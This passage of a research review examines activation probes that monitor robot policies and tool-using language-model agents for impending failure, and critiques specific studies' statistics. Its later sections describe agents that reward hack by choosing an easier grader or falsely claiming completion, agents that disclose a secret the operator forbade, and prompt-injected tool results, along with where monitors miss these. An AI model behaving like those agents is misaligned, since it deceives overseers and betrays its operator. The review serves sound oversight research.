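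Asynchronous inference also makes it easy to misread a log. If the pot slips at timestep 26, the reading from the call at timestep 25 arrives five timesteps after that call and may be low, because its images show the pot still in the gripper. If the log records only when readings arrive, the probe would seem to have missed the slip. The first reading that can reflect the slip arrives around timestep 56, 600 milliseconds after it. Each log entry should therefore include when the images were taken as well as when the reading arrived.

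Published delay figures won't always provide this information, because papers define delay differently. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) includes all the time from camera capture to the motor command, while *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) leaves out the time taken to obtain the observation.

Some methods also change the policy's input. *VLASH* (2025) adds the queued movements to the robot's current position, so the policy plans from where the arm will be when the new chunk starts, although the images still show where it was. *Pixel* (2026) feeds the queued actions to the policy as the beginning of its next chunk. A probe trained on recordings from a robot that pauses for each call would probably need retraining for either system, because its training data wouldn't include these combinations of inputs.

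### Encoded, predictive or in control

Matching a reading to the right call doesn't show that the two are related in substance. An activation may *encode* a fact, such as which object the instruction names. The fact may also *predict* the episode's outcome, and it may *govern* the action, meaning that the robot would move differently if the fact were different. A probe's accuracy is evidence of encoding, and an AUROC on outcomes is evidence of prediction. To show that a fact governs the action, researchers have to change the fact and see whether the movement changes.

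Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with the instruction in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. For example, if the usual task was to pick up the tomato sauce, the new instruction might name the barbecue sauce. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Object, a suite of ten pick-and-place tasks, and in six real scenes. The table shows how often the robot approached each object and how often it completed the task with that object, as percentages of attempts.

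| Policy and setting | Requested object: approached | Requested object: completed | Usual object: approached | Usual object: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The robots nearly always went for the usual object, even though linear probes on the same two policies identified the requested object almost perfectly. In LIBERO-Object, a probe that always identified the requested object would have correctly predicted the robot's next grasp in 13% of attempts with π0.5 and 1.3% with GR00T. With the usual instructions, the same probe would have seemed an excellent predictor, because the requested object is the usual one.

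The encoding result is not very surprising, because the probes read the average activation of the instruction's tokens, and the instruction names the object. Recovering the name shows that the network retains it, but a keyword search of the instruction would also find it. A probe on the action expert would have been a harder test, because that network generates the robot's actions.

The policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share a scene. On LIBERO-Object it fell less, from 98.2% to 64.9%, presumably because the scene alone usually reveals the task.

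Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action through the network's attention, which passes information between tokens. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. They describe this influence as weak, but its size doesn't seem to determine whether the robot complies. GR00T had a larger instruction share on LIBERO (18.5–23.4%) than on the real robot (13.5%), but approached the requested object less often on LIBERO. They don't claim to have found the mechanism, but their analysis of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning suggests that training on scenes that each had one habitual task made the scene more prominent in the activations.

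Another way to test whether information in the activations controls the action is to change the activations directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run with one instruction into a run with another and measures the effect on the action. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded strongly to directional words and to an empty instruction, but little to abstract rephrasing or to the names of absent objects. Control therefore depends on which information is tested, and a direction in the instruction may control the movement even when an object's name does not.

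*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that task information was linearly decodable in every policy it examined. In 34 episodes of a LIBERO suite, success fell from 100% to 65% when the policy received another task's instruction, and to 21% when it received the correct instruction but had activations from another task throughout its backbone. The backbone's activations therefore matter for the action, but the drop in success doesn't show which information in them was responsible. The other task's activations may simply have disrupted the network.

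### Probes for the direction of movement

A probe can try to predict the movement itself instead of whether an episode will fail. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026 workshop), Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to predict the direction of the action and the state of the gripper on LIBERO. They then summarised the probes' outputs over each episode and tested whether these summaries predicted failure.

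The direction probe's confidence was the strongest sign of failure in the paper. Attention patterns also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker. Much of the signal disappeared when probes were trained on random labels as a control, so it seems to depend on real information about direction. The abstract ranks the signals but gives no AUROCs, so the result can't be compared with those of other monitors.

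This design comes closest to relating a reading to the next action, because the action supplies the label. The predicted direction gives a monitor no new information, since the policy already outputs the planned movement. The probe's confidence may add some, for example if it drops when the policy is about equally likely to produce either of two plans. One could test this by sampling several action chunks from the policy for the same images and checking whether the probe is less confident when the chunks move in different directions. The summaries cover whole episodes, so they don't show whether confidence drops before the particular movement that goes wrong.

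### Handing control to a stronger policy

If a score helps predict what happens next, acting on it should help more than acting at other times. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this in simulation. A small policy, SmolVLA, controls the robot until a probe on its action expert raises an alarm, and then a version of π0.5 with nine times as many parameters takes over. The probe learned to predict failure from the first 30% of each training episode.

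A set of rules, called the gate, decides when to switch:

1. The score must exceed a threshold that about 10% of early readings from successful episodes exceed.
2. No switch may happen in the first 20% of the episode.
3. The number of alarms may not exceed 5% of the episode's timesteps.
4. Control passes at the next chunk boundary, so up to ten more of SmolVLA's actions may run first. At LIBERO's 20 timesteps per second, that is half a second.
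5. π0.5 keeps control for at least three chunks. SmolVLA gets it back only after the score has stayed below a second, lower threshold.

The limit on alarms has no practical effect, because each alarm gives π0.5 at least 30 timesteps and the permitted number of alarms would cover one and a half times the length of the episode. The released version of *AEGIS* is also simpler than the one in the paper. Its model card describes a logistic probe with a constant threshold, while the paper describes a two-layer network and a threshold that varies over time.

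Chen ran 700 episodes on ten LIBERO tasks under each condition, with matching starting states. SmolVLA failed in 646 of them. The "blind" control gave π0.5 the same number of steps at similar points in the episode but ignored the score, and another control switched at random.

| Condition | Success in all episodes | SmolVLA failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | 7.7% | – |
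| Switch to π0.5 on an alarm | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| Switch to π0.5, blind | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Switch to π0.5, random | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Switch to GR00T N1.7 on an alarm | 19.1% | 15.5% |
| Roll back and retry | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| π0.5 throughout | 36.0% | 31.9% |

Switching to π0.5 when the alarm fired recovered about twice as many failures as either control, with π0.5 in charge for 38% of the steps. This is good evidence that the score contains information about when help is useful. Few other studies of these monitors have included such controls. The result doesn't show that the activations behind the score caused SmolVLA's mistakes, because the switch replaces the whole policy.

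The size of the alarm's advantage is uncertain. Chen repeated 212 of the 700 episodes on other computers, where small numerical differences could change the outcome. The alarm beat both controls in all 2,000 random choices among the available runs, but its median lead fell from 5.4 to 2.5 points over the blind control and from 5.0 to 2.7 points over the random control.

The significance tests also contain a discrepancy. Chen says they cover only the episodes that SmolVLA failed, but the counts for the blind control match the difference over all 700 episodes. This matters little here because even in the least favourable case, where the alarm and the blind control never recovered the same episode, a gap of 65 to 30 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

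Rolling the simulation back to an earlier state and trying again worked better than switching to π0.5 when the alarm went off. According to the method section, SmolVLA itself made the retry on a matched budget, but according to the results section, a strong policy did, so the comparison is hard to interpret. A physical robot couldn't use this baseline anyway, because it can't return to an earlier state after dropping a pot.

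The most puzzling result is that π0.5 succeeded in only 36% of episodes when it controlled the robot throughout. Chen's pilot had put the figure near 95%, and π0.5 reached 98.8% on the same suite in Jiang and colleagues' tests. SmolVLA also did far worse than in the pilot, where it succeeded about a third of the time. Something in the set-up may have impaired both policies. The comparison between the alarm and the controls is still fair, since all three used the same backup, but the recovery rates may not carry over to a system that works properly.

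### Choosing among possible actions

One can also keep the policy, have it propose several plans, and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues tried this with π0.5 and the probe they had tested on moments from the same task and timestep. At each decision, the policy sampled 16 action chunks, and the selector evaluated the first five actions of each.

A backbone probe can't rank 16 plans made from the same images, so Zhang and colleagues executed each five-action sequence in the simulator, applied the probe to the resulting observation and then restored the original state. If any sequences completed the task, the selector chose among them by probe score. Otherwise, it put the probe score and the simulator's reward on a common scale and chose by their sum. The robot then executed the selected sequence.

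| Task | π0.5's ordinary plan | Random choice among 16 | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

With 300 episodes per method, the guided choice was clearly better than a random one at pushing the plate and somewhat better on the wine rack, but it made no real difference on the drawer. Random choice alone produced 7 of the 17.6 points gained on the plate. Some of those 7 points may come from more frequent replanning, because the robot executes its chunks differently under random choice than under the ordinary plan.

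We can't attribute the rest of the gain to the probe alone, because the selector also used information about whether each sequence completed the task and how much reward it earned. The main comparison doesn't include a selector that used only this information. Adding one would show what the probe contributes. The guided choice also took more than 20 times as long per episode as the ordinary plan. Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, not as a controller for a real robot, which can't try 16 action sequences and then return to its starting state.

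Another of their tests casts doubt on whether the score measures progress towards the requested goal. They kept the image fixed and swapped the instruction. A probe that measured such progress should usually have scored the original instruction higher, but this one did so in only 53.7% of pairs, and the average difference reversed with a different training seed or layer. The score seems to reflect mainly whether the scene looks like one from a successful attempt. That may be enough to choose between plans for a familiar task, but it wouldn't reveal that the robot is doing the wrong task well.

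### Pausing and nudging the robot

Podolinsky and colleagues use VLA-TuG's estimate of the failure type to choose a correction. In their demonstrations, an alarm pauses the policy, a simple rule or an expert model moves the arm, and the policy resumes. In simulation, the gripper was about to put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer, and a nudge to the left led it to the correct one. On the real robot, the gripper missed a mushroom without help but grasped it after the system moved the wrist camera towards it.

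These are individual examples without a measured success rate, and Podolinsky and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not evaluate the steering. The introduction therefore gives no figures to support its claim that steering can lead to "enhanced success rates". Most of the benefit might come from the nudge itself, since moving the arm towards the right place could help whether or not the probe had raised an alarm. Running Chen's random and blind controls here too would show whether it does.

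Choosing the right correction may also be difficult on a new task. For the real robot, the probe's first prediction of the failure type was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

### Interventions change the episodes

Researchers train a failure probe on episodes in which nobody intervened, so its score estimates what will happen if the policy continues without intervention. If an alarm leads to an intervention, the outcome no longer shows whether that estimate was right.

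Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 100 episodes, 90 of which would have failed without intervention. An operator takes over and rescues 60 of those 90, and the ten that would have succeeded anyway still do. The log now shows 70 successes after an alarm. If we count only the failed episodes as correct alarms, only 30% of the alarms appear correct, when the true figure is 90%. Training the probe on these outcomes would teach it that the states in which it correctly raised an alarm are mostly safe.

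The probe's readings are also unreliable after an intervention. In AEGIS, SmolVLA keeps running in the background while π0.5 moves the arm, and SmolVLA's activations determine when it regains control. But the probe was trained on states that SmolVLA reached on its own. Chen found that the probe's AUROC was 0.764 when it used the first 30% of each episode and fell when it included later steps. He attributes the drop to steps after the switch to π0.5.

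Until the first alarm, an episode runs as it would have without a monitor. A false-alarm rate calibrated on undisturbed episodes can therefore still apply to the first alarm, but not to later ones.

An intervention can also ruin an attempt that was going well. The alarm-triggered switch to π0.5 turned 65 of SmolVLA's 646 failures (10%) into successes, but also 10 of its 54 successes (19%) into failures. It helped overall only because SmolVLA failed so often. If the same rates applied to a policy that succeeded in 90% of 700 attempts, the switch would rescue 7 episodes and spoil about 117, and the success rate would fall to 74%. At these rates, the switch would raise the success rate only for a policy that fails in more than about 65% of its attempts. The same calculation applies to any intervention, though the 19% comes from only 54 episodes and a backup that worked properly would probably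 spoil far fewer.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off in language-model agents. Interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points. The paper proposes a 50-task pilot before deployment to estimate whether intervening will help or harm.

In tasks where a robot's failure would do no damage, a pilot study could run the monitor in every episode but act on its alarms in only a random half of episodes. The alarms that aren't acted on show how often the score is right, and comparing the two halves shows whether intervening helps. The episodes without interventions can also be used to retrain the probe.

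## Does the method carry over to language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent works in a loop like a robot's, but with text instead of images. The model reads the conversation so far, often writes out reasoning, and ends with a reply or a *tool call*, which is a request for a program to do something such as read a file or buy an item. The program's result is added to the conversation, and the model runs again. A probe can read the activations on every run, so the basic method carries over, but the units of time need more care.

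| Unit | What it covers | Closest robot unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One word or word fragment, read or written | Generated token |
| Reasoning segment | The text the model writes before it acts | Flow-matching steps |
| Model call | One request to the model, ending in a reply or a tool call | Policy call |
| Tool call | One action in the environment | Action chunk |
| Turn or round | Everything the agent does in response to new messages, often several calls | None |
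| Episode | The whole task | Episode |

In papers on these agents, a "step" is usually one piece of reasoning plus the action that follows it, which corresponds to one model call.

A language-model agent can generate many more tokens per call than a robot's model, so researchers have to choose which ones to read. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per call, while Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, allowed one language model up to 4,096. A reading at the last input token is available before the model writes anything. Readings from the reasoning tokens come later, but still before the reply or tool call, and researchers have to decide how to combine them. Raghav took the maximum over the reasoning tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.93 on development data, but the average gave 0.98.

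Language models also reread earlier text, so a failed tool call stays in their input at later steps. The robot policies described so far plan from the current images, which no longer show a pot once it rolls out of view. If a conversation has 10,000 tokens and the latest call adds 500, about 95% of the next input is old text. Even a probe without memory therefore has access to information about earlier steps, but its successive readings share most of their input and don't count as independent evidence.

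The probe may also react to something that happened much earlier in the episode. Raghav's probe predicts whether an agent is about to disclose a protected value. Once the agent discloses it, the value is part of every later input, so Raghav stops scoring at the first disclosure. The probe could also pick up an earlier promise to share the value, but removing the calls that followed such a promise lowered the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97 for one model and from 0.91 to 0.88 for the other.

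### Labelling a step by how the episode could continue

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled individual steps without asking anyone to mark when a failure began. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on two text-only simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, the agent does simple experiments and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the sub-goals it reaches. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, such as washing a tomato and putting it on a shelf, and earns a reward only for finishing.

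A step's reward r is the average final reward when the agent plays out the rest of the episode several times from that point. If four of ten continuations finish an ALFWorld task, the step gets a reward of 0.4.

They then use conformal prediction to turn r into a label. This requires a calibration set of n successful steps and another of m failing steps, each with its own reward:

p_success = (1 + number of successful steps with a reward of r or less) / (n + 1)

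p_failure = (1 + number of failing steps with a reward of r or more) / (m + 1)

A small p-value means the reward would be unusual for that kind of step. A step counts as a success if p_success is at least 0.1 and p_failure is below 0.1, and as a failure if p_failure is at least 0.1 and p_success is below 0.1.

Suppose there are 19 successful and 19 failing calibration steps. For a new step with r = 0.9, 12 of the successful steps have a reward of 0.9 or lower, and none of the failing steps has a reward of 0.9 or higher. Then p_success is 13/20 = 0.65 and p_failure is 1/20 = 0.05, so the step is labeled a success. For a step with r = 0.5, the counts might be 3 and 4, which gives 0.20 and 0.25. Both success and failure remain plausible, so the step gets no label.

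If new steps resemble the calibration steps, the procedure mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes. This guarantee depends on how Kaur and colleagues decided which calibration steps were successful, which the main text doesn't explain. Leaving out ambiguous steps also makes classification easier, as did the gap that Mahato and Ren left before a robot's failure, but a live monitor would have to score those steps too.

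Kaur and colleagues train a separate linear probe for each step number and layer, using the activation at the last token of the history. This rules out elapsed time as a shortcut, because all of a probe's data come from the same step number. The table gives the accuracy over steps 2 to 10 and four layers.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 83% | 100% |
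| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 50% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 60% | 95% |

The ScienceWorld accuracies are high, but they probably come from very few test steps. At step 10 on new tasks, every accuracy is either 50% or 100%, which would fit a test set of two steps. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 test steps at each step number. With 20 test steps and an accuracy near the ALFWorld average of 78%, the standard error of a single figure is about nine points.

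The F1 scores raise another doubt. F1 measures how well a classifier finds one class and ignores correct answers about the other. For familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the paper reports an F1 of 0.67 where the accuracy is 100%, which is impossible. The F1 scores in that table are consistent with the accuracies for new tasks, so the captions of the two F1 tables are probably swapped. If so, step 8 on new tasks has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86. This is possible only if nearly all the correct answers were about one class, and always guessing that class would have done about as well.

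In ScienceWorld, the probes were already 100% accurate at step 2, which is the agent's first real action because its first reply is always "OK". Accuracy in ALFWorld was also highest at step 2. If the probes were detecting mistakes as they happened, accuracy should improve once the agent had made some. The probes may instead be distinguishing tasks the agent can do from tasks it can't.

*Goal-Drift Probes* tests for the elapsed-time shortcut more directly. Using a different language model, its probes predicted failure in ALFWorld three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. After the step number was linearly removed from the activations, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. Linear removal can leave nonlinear relationships behind, such as a sharp change after step 30, but simply tracking elapsed time probably doesn't explain the result. The probes could also have relied on the task's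 identity, which was predictable from the same activations with 83% balanced accuracy, although the failure signal reportedly carried over to task types left out of training.

### High reward-hacking scores without an exploit

*Reward hacking* means doing well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied it in a modified ALFWorld, where the agent could also choose an easier grader or falsely claim to have finished. They fine-tuned several versions of each language model, one on harmless examples (Control), one on examples of reward hacking (Hack), and the others on mixtures of the two.

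The monitor comes from Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao's *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. It uses a sparse autoencoder to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A linear classifier trained to tell Hack from Control then gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the average score for five versions of a Qwen model and how often each behaved badly.

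| Version | Average score | Bad actions of any kind | Chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.495 | 42.7% | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 39.9% | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 55.5% | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 77.2% | 22.5% |
| Hack | 0.966 | 60.4% | 1.0% |

Hack has the highest score but chose the easy grader in only 1% of steps. Mix10 has the lowest score and did so more often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score identifies a state of the policy, which leads to an exploit only in some situations. (They give Mix50's exploit rate as 45%, but this seems to count the same actions twice. It is the sum of two identical columns, and halving all the exploit rates gives the 184 exploits in their prediction data.)

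They then tested whether the score could predict the next step's action. For each reasoning segment, they computed the average score, the final score, the average over the last fifth of the tokens, the slope over that fifth, and the change from early to late tokens. They did the same for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The context features included the step number, the type of the previous action, the reasoning budget, and whether a gameable action was available.

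A logistic model combined these features. The table gives its AUROC and the gain in AUPRC over a random ranking.

| Features | Bad action: AUROC | Bad action: AUPRC gain | Exploit: AUROC | Exploit: AUPRC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 0.769 | 0.109 |
| Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | – | – |
| Activation score and entropy | – | – | 0.744 | 0.131 |
| All of these and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 0.756 | 0.111 |

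Entropy and context clearly help to predict bad actions. Entropy shows when the model is undecided, and context shows what it can do. A high reward-hacking score can't lead to an exploit if the environment has nothing to exploit. The benefit is less clear for exploits specifically, because adding entropy raises the AUPRC but lowers the AUROC.

These tests pool all five versions, so a monitor could do well just by recognising which version is running, as a robot monitor could by recognising the task. The rates in the first table imply that a score equal to each version's exploit rate would have an AUROC of about 0.90, well above every monitor's. For bad actions it would be about 0.62, which only the full combination beats. Within Mix50 alone, the activation score did reach an AUROC of 0.834 for exploits, but that result is based on 39 exploits and is the best from several reasoning budgets.

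The timing also makes prediction harder. The features come from the reasoning at one step, but the label comes from the action at the next step, after the agent has acted and received a new observation. The score might better predict the action that immediately follows the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao also found no consistent rise in the score before risky actions, so a rule that waits for a rising score would be unreliable.

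The evidence from WebShop, a simulated online shop, is more limited. The Qwen model made 30 bad purchases, which a predictor using activation and entropy detected with an AUROC of 0.596. Two other model families made only 12 and 5 bad purchases.

### Which call will disclose the value?

Raghav tested whether a probe could identify a disclosure just before it happened. In each of six workplace scenarios, the agent's operator had told it not to share a particular value, such as an access token or a reserve price. Each episode had up to 20 rounds, in which a second agent posted to a shared channel and the monitored agent responded with one or more calls. A call counted as a disclosure if its reply or tool call contained the exact value.

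The probe reads the activation at the last token of the input. For gpt-oss-20b, which writes reasoning before it answers, a second probe reads that reasoning. Scoring starts after the agent has read the file containing the value, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting that the agent had read the file.

Raghav compares each call only with calls from the same scenario and round. Without this matching, a score could do well just by identifying the scenario or by falling from round to round, because some scenarios lead to disclosure more often than others and disclosures tend to come in early rounds. In LIBERO, a score that rose over time would do well instead, because failed episodes last longest. Matching reduces such scores to chance, as it did for robots.

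Matching calls by scenario and round greatly lowered the AUROC of Jev, a commercial language model that gives the probability of "yes" to a fixed question. Jev received the conversation with the value masked and estimated whether the next reply would disclose it. On gpt-oss-20b, its AUROC was 0.86 over all calls but 0.40 within the same scenario and round. Its estimates identified the situations in which disclosures occur, but not which calls in those situations disclosed the value.

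Matching leaves fewer calls to compare. In the Qwen3-32B test episodes, 457 of 1,825 calls came from groups with both kinds of call, although these groups included all 38 disclosures. The table gives the matched AUROCs. The development results are on scenarios left out of training, while the test results are on new episodes of scenarios used in training.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B, development | Qwen3-32B, test | gpt-oss-20b, development | gpt-oss-20b, test |
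|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last input token | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the reasoning | – | – | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 | – |
| Jev, reading the input | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.40 | – |
| Jev, reading the reasoning | – | – | 0.60 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, reading the reasoning | – | – | 0.36 | – |
| Whether the agent has just read the file | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |

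The bag-of-words classifier uses only how often words and word pairs occur. It learned from the same labelled calls as the probe and nearly matched it. The probe's lead on development data was 0.035 for Qwen3-32B and 0.043 for gpt-oss-20b. On the Qwen3-32B test episodes it was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. Most of the probe's advantage over Jev and GPT-5-nano therefore seems to come from training on labelled examples. The table gives the bag-of-words classifier a slight advantage, because it shows the better of two versions for each model, one that reads the full input and one that reads only the latest message.

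Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* why this shouldn't be surprising. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. A probe can still make the information in the text easier to extract, and may need fewer examples to do so. The same argument applies to robots, where a general-purpose image encoder captured most of the signal.

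The probe's warning comes at the last moment. Raghav trained it to answer four questions about the development episodes.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call disclose the value? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it happen in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will it happen at any point in the episode? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

When Raghav reran episodes from the same state, they often ended differently. The outcome was probably not yet determined at many of these calls, and if so, no probe could have predicted it reliably.

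### Which difficulties from robots recur?

False alarms build up over an episode here too. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes exceeded it. On the Qwen3-32B test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 disclosing calls and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes without a disclosure. But those episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, and 30 of 51 contained at least one alarm. With a stricter threshold that flagged about one in twenty of these episodes, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 disclosures in time. That result is optimistic because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes. When the threshold was instead set on the training episodes to flag one in twenty, it flagged 29% of the test episodes without a disclosure.

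On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain malicious instructions, Gao found an even larger gap between how well a monitor ranks cases and how well its alarms work. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, yet with a threshold meant to flag 5% of cases with a safe attempt, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to flag 10%, flagged 18.7% and 20.0%. Each case consisted of ten attempts, so these rates apply to an agent that retries a task rather than one that tries it once.

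Calibration data can also be as scarce for these agents as for a real robot. On ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had 23 independent safe cases. Certifying a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 29 such cases, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

In tool-using agents, what activations encode can also differ from what the monitor is meant to detect. Raghav's probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, not that it breaks a rule. When Raghav changed the operator's rule to permit sharing and replayed the same conversations, the probe's median score for disclosing calls didn't change. In new episodes, 98% of forbidden disclosures made right after the agent read the file scored above the threshold, but so did 97% of permitted ones. When the agent hadn't just read the file, 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones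 did. Srivastava and Aqlan's goal probe had a similar weakness when it failed to account for the word "not" in a robot's instruction.

Experiments that change the activations give only limited evidence that this can control an agent's behaviour. Wilhelm and Kao reduced exploits in some mixed versions by pushing activations away from the reward-hacking direction, but the effect varied between settings. Kaur and colleagues pushed activations towards success at step 3, which improved ScienceWorld results by 1.1%, while choosing the best of several attempts improved them by 2.8%.

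Matching a reading to an action is much easier for language-model agents than for robots. In these studies, each model call produces its own reply or tool call, so no action mixes several plans, and no earlier chunk of actions is still running when a new reading arrives. The software can also hold a tool call until the score is ready, whereas a robot can't pause a falling pot. Some of the timing problems could return if an agent runs several tools at once.

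Labeling is sometimes easier too, because an exact text match identifies the call that disclosed a value, and no annotator has to judge when the failure began. But a filter on the agent's output could find the same text, and Raghav didn't test reworded or encoded disclosures, where a probe would be most useful. Gradual failures, such as an agent losing track of its task, have no such marker. Kaur and colleagues' repeated continuations can label them in a simulator, but not when the agent's tools send emails or spend money, because those actions can't be undone.
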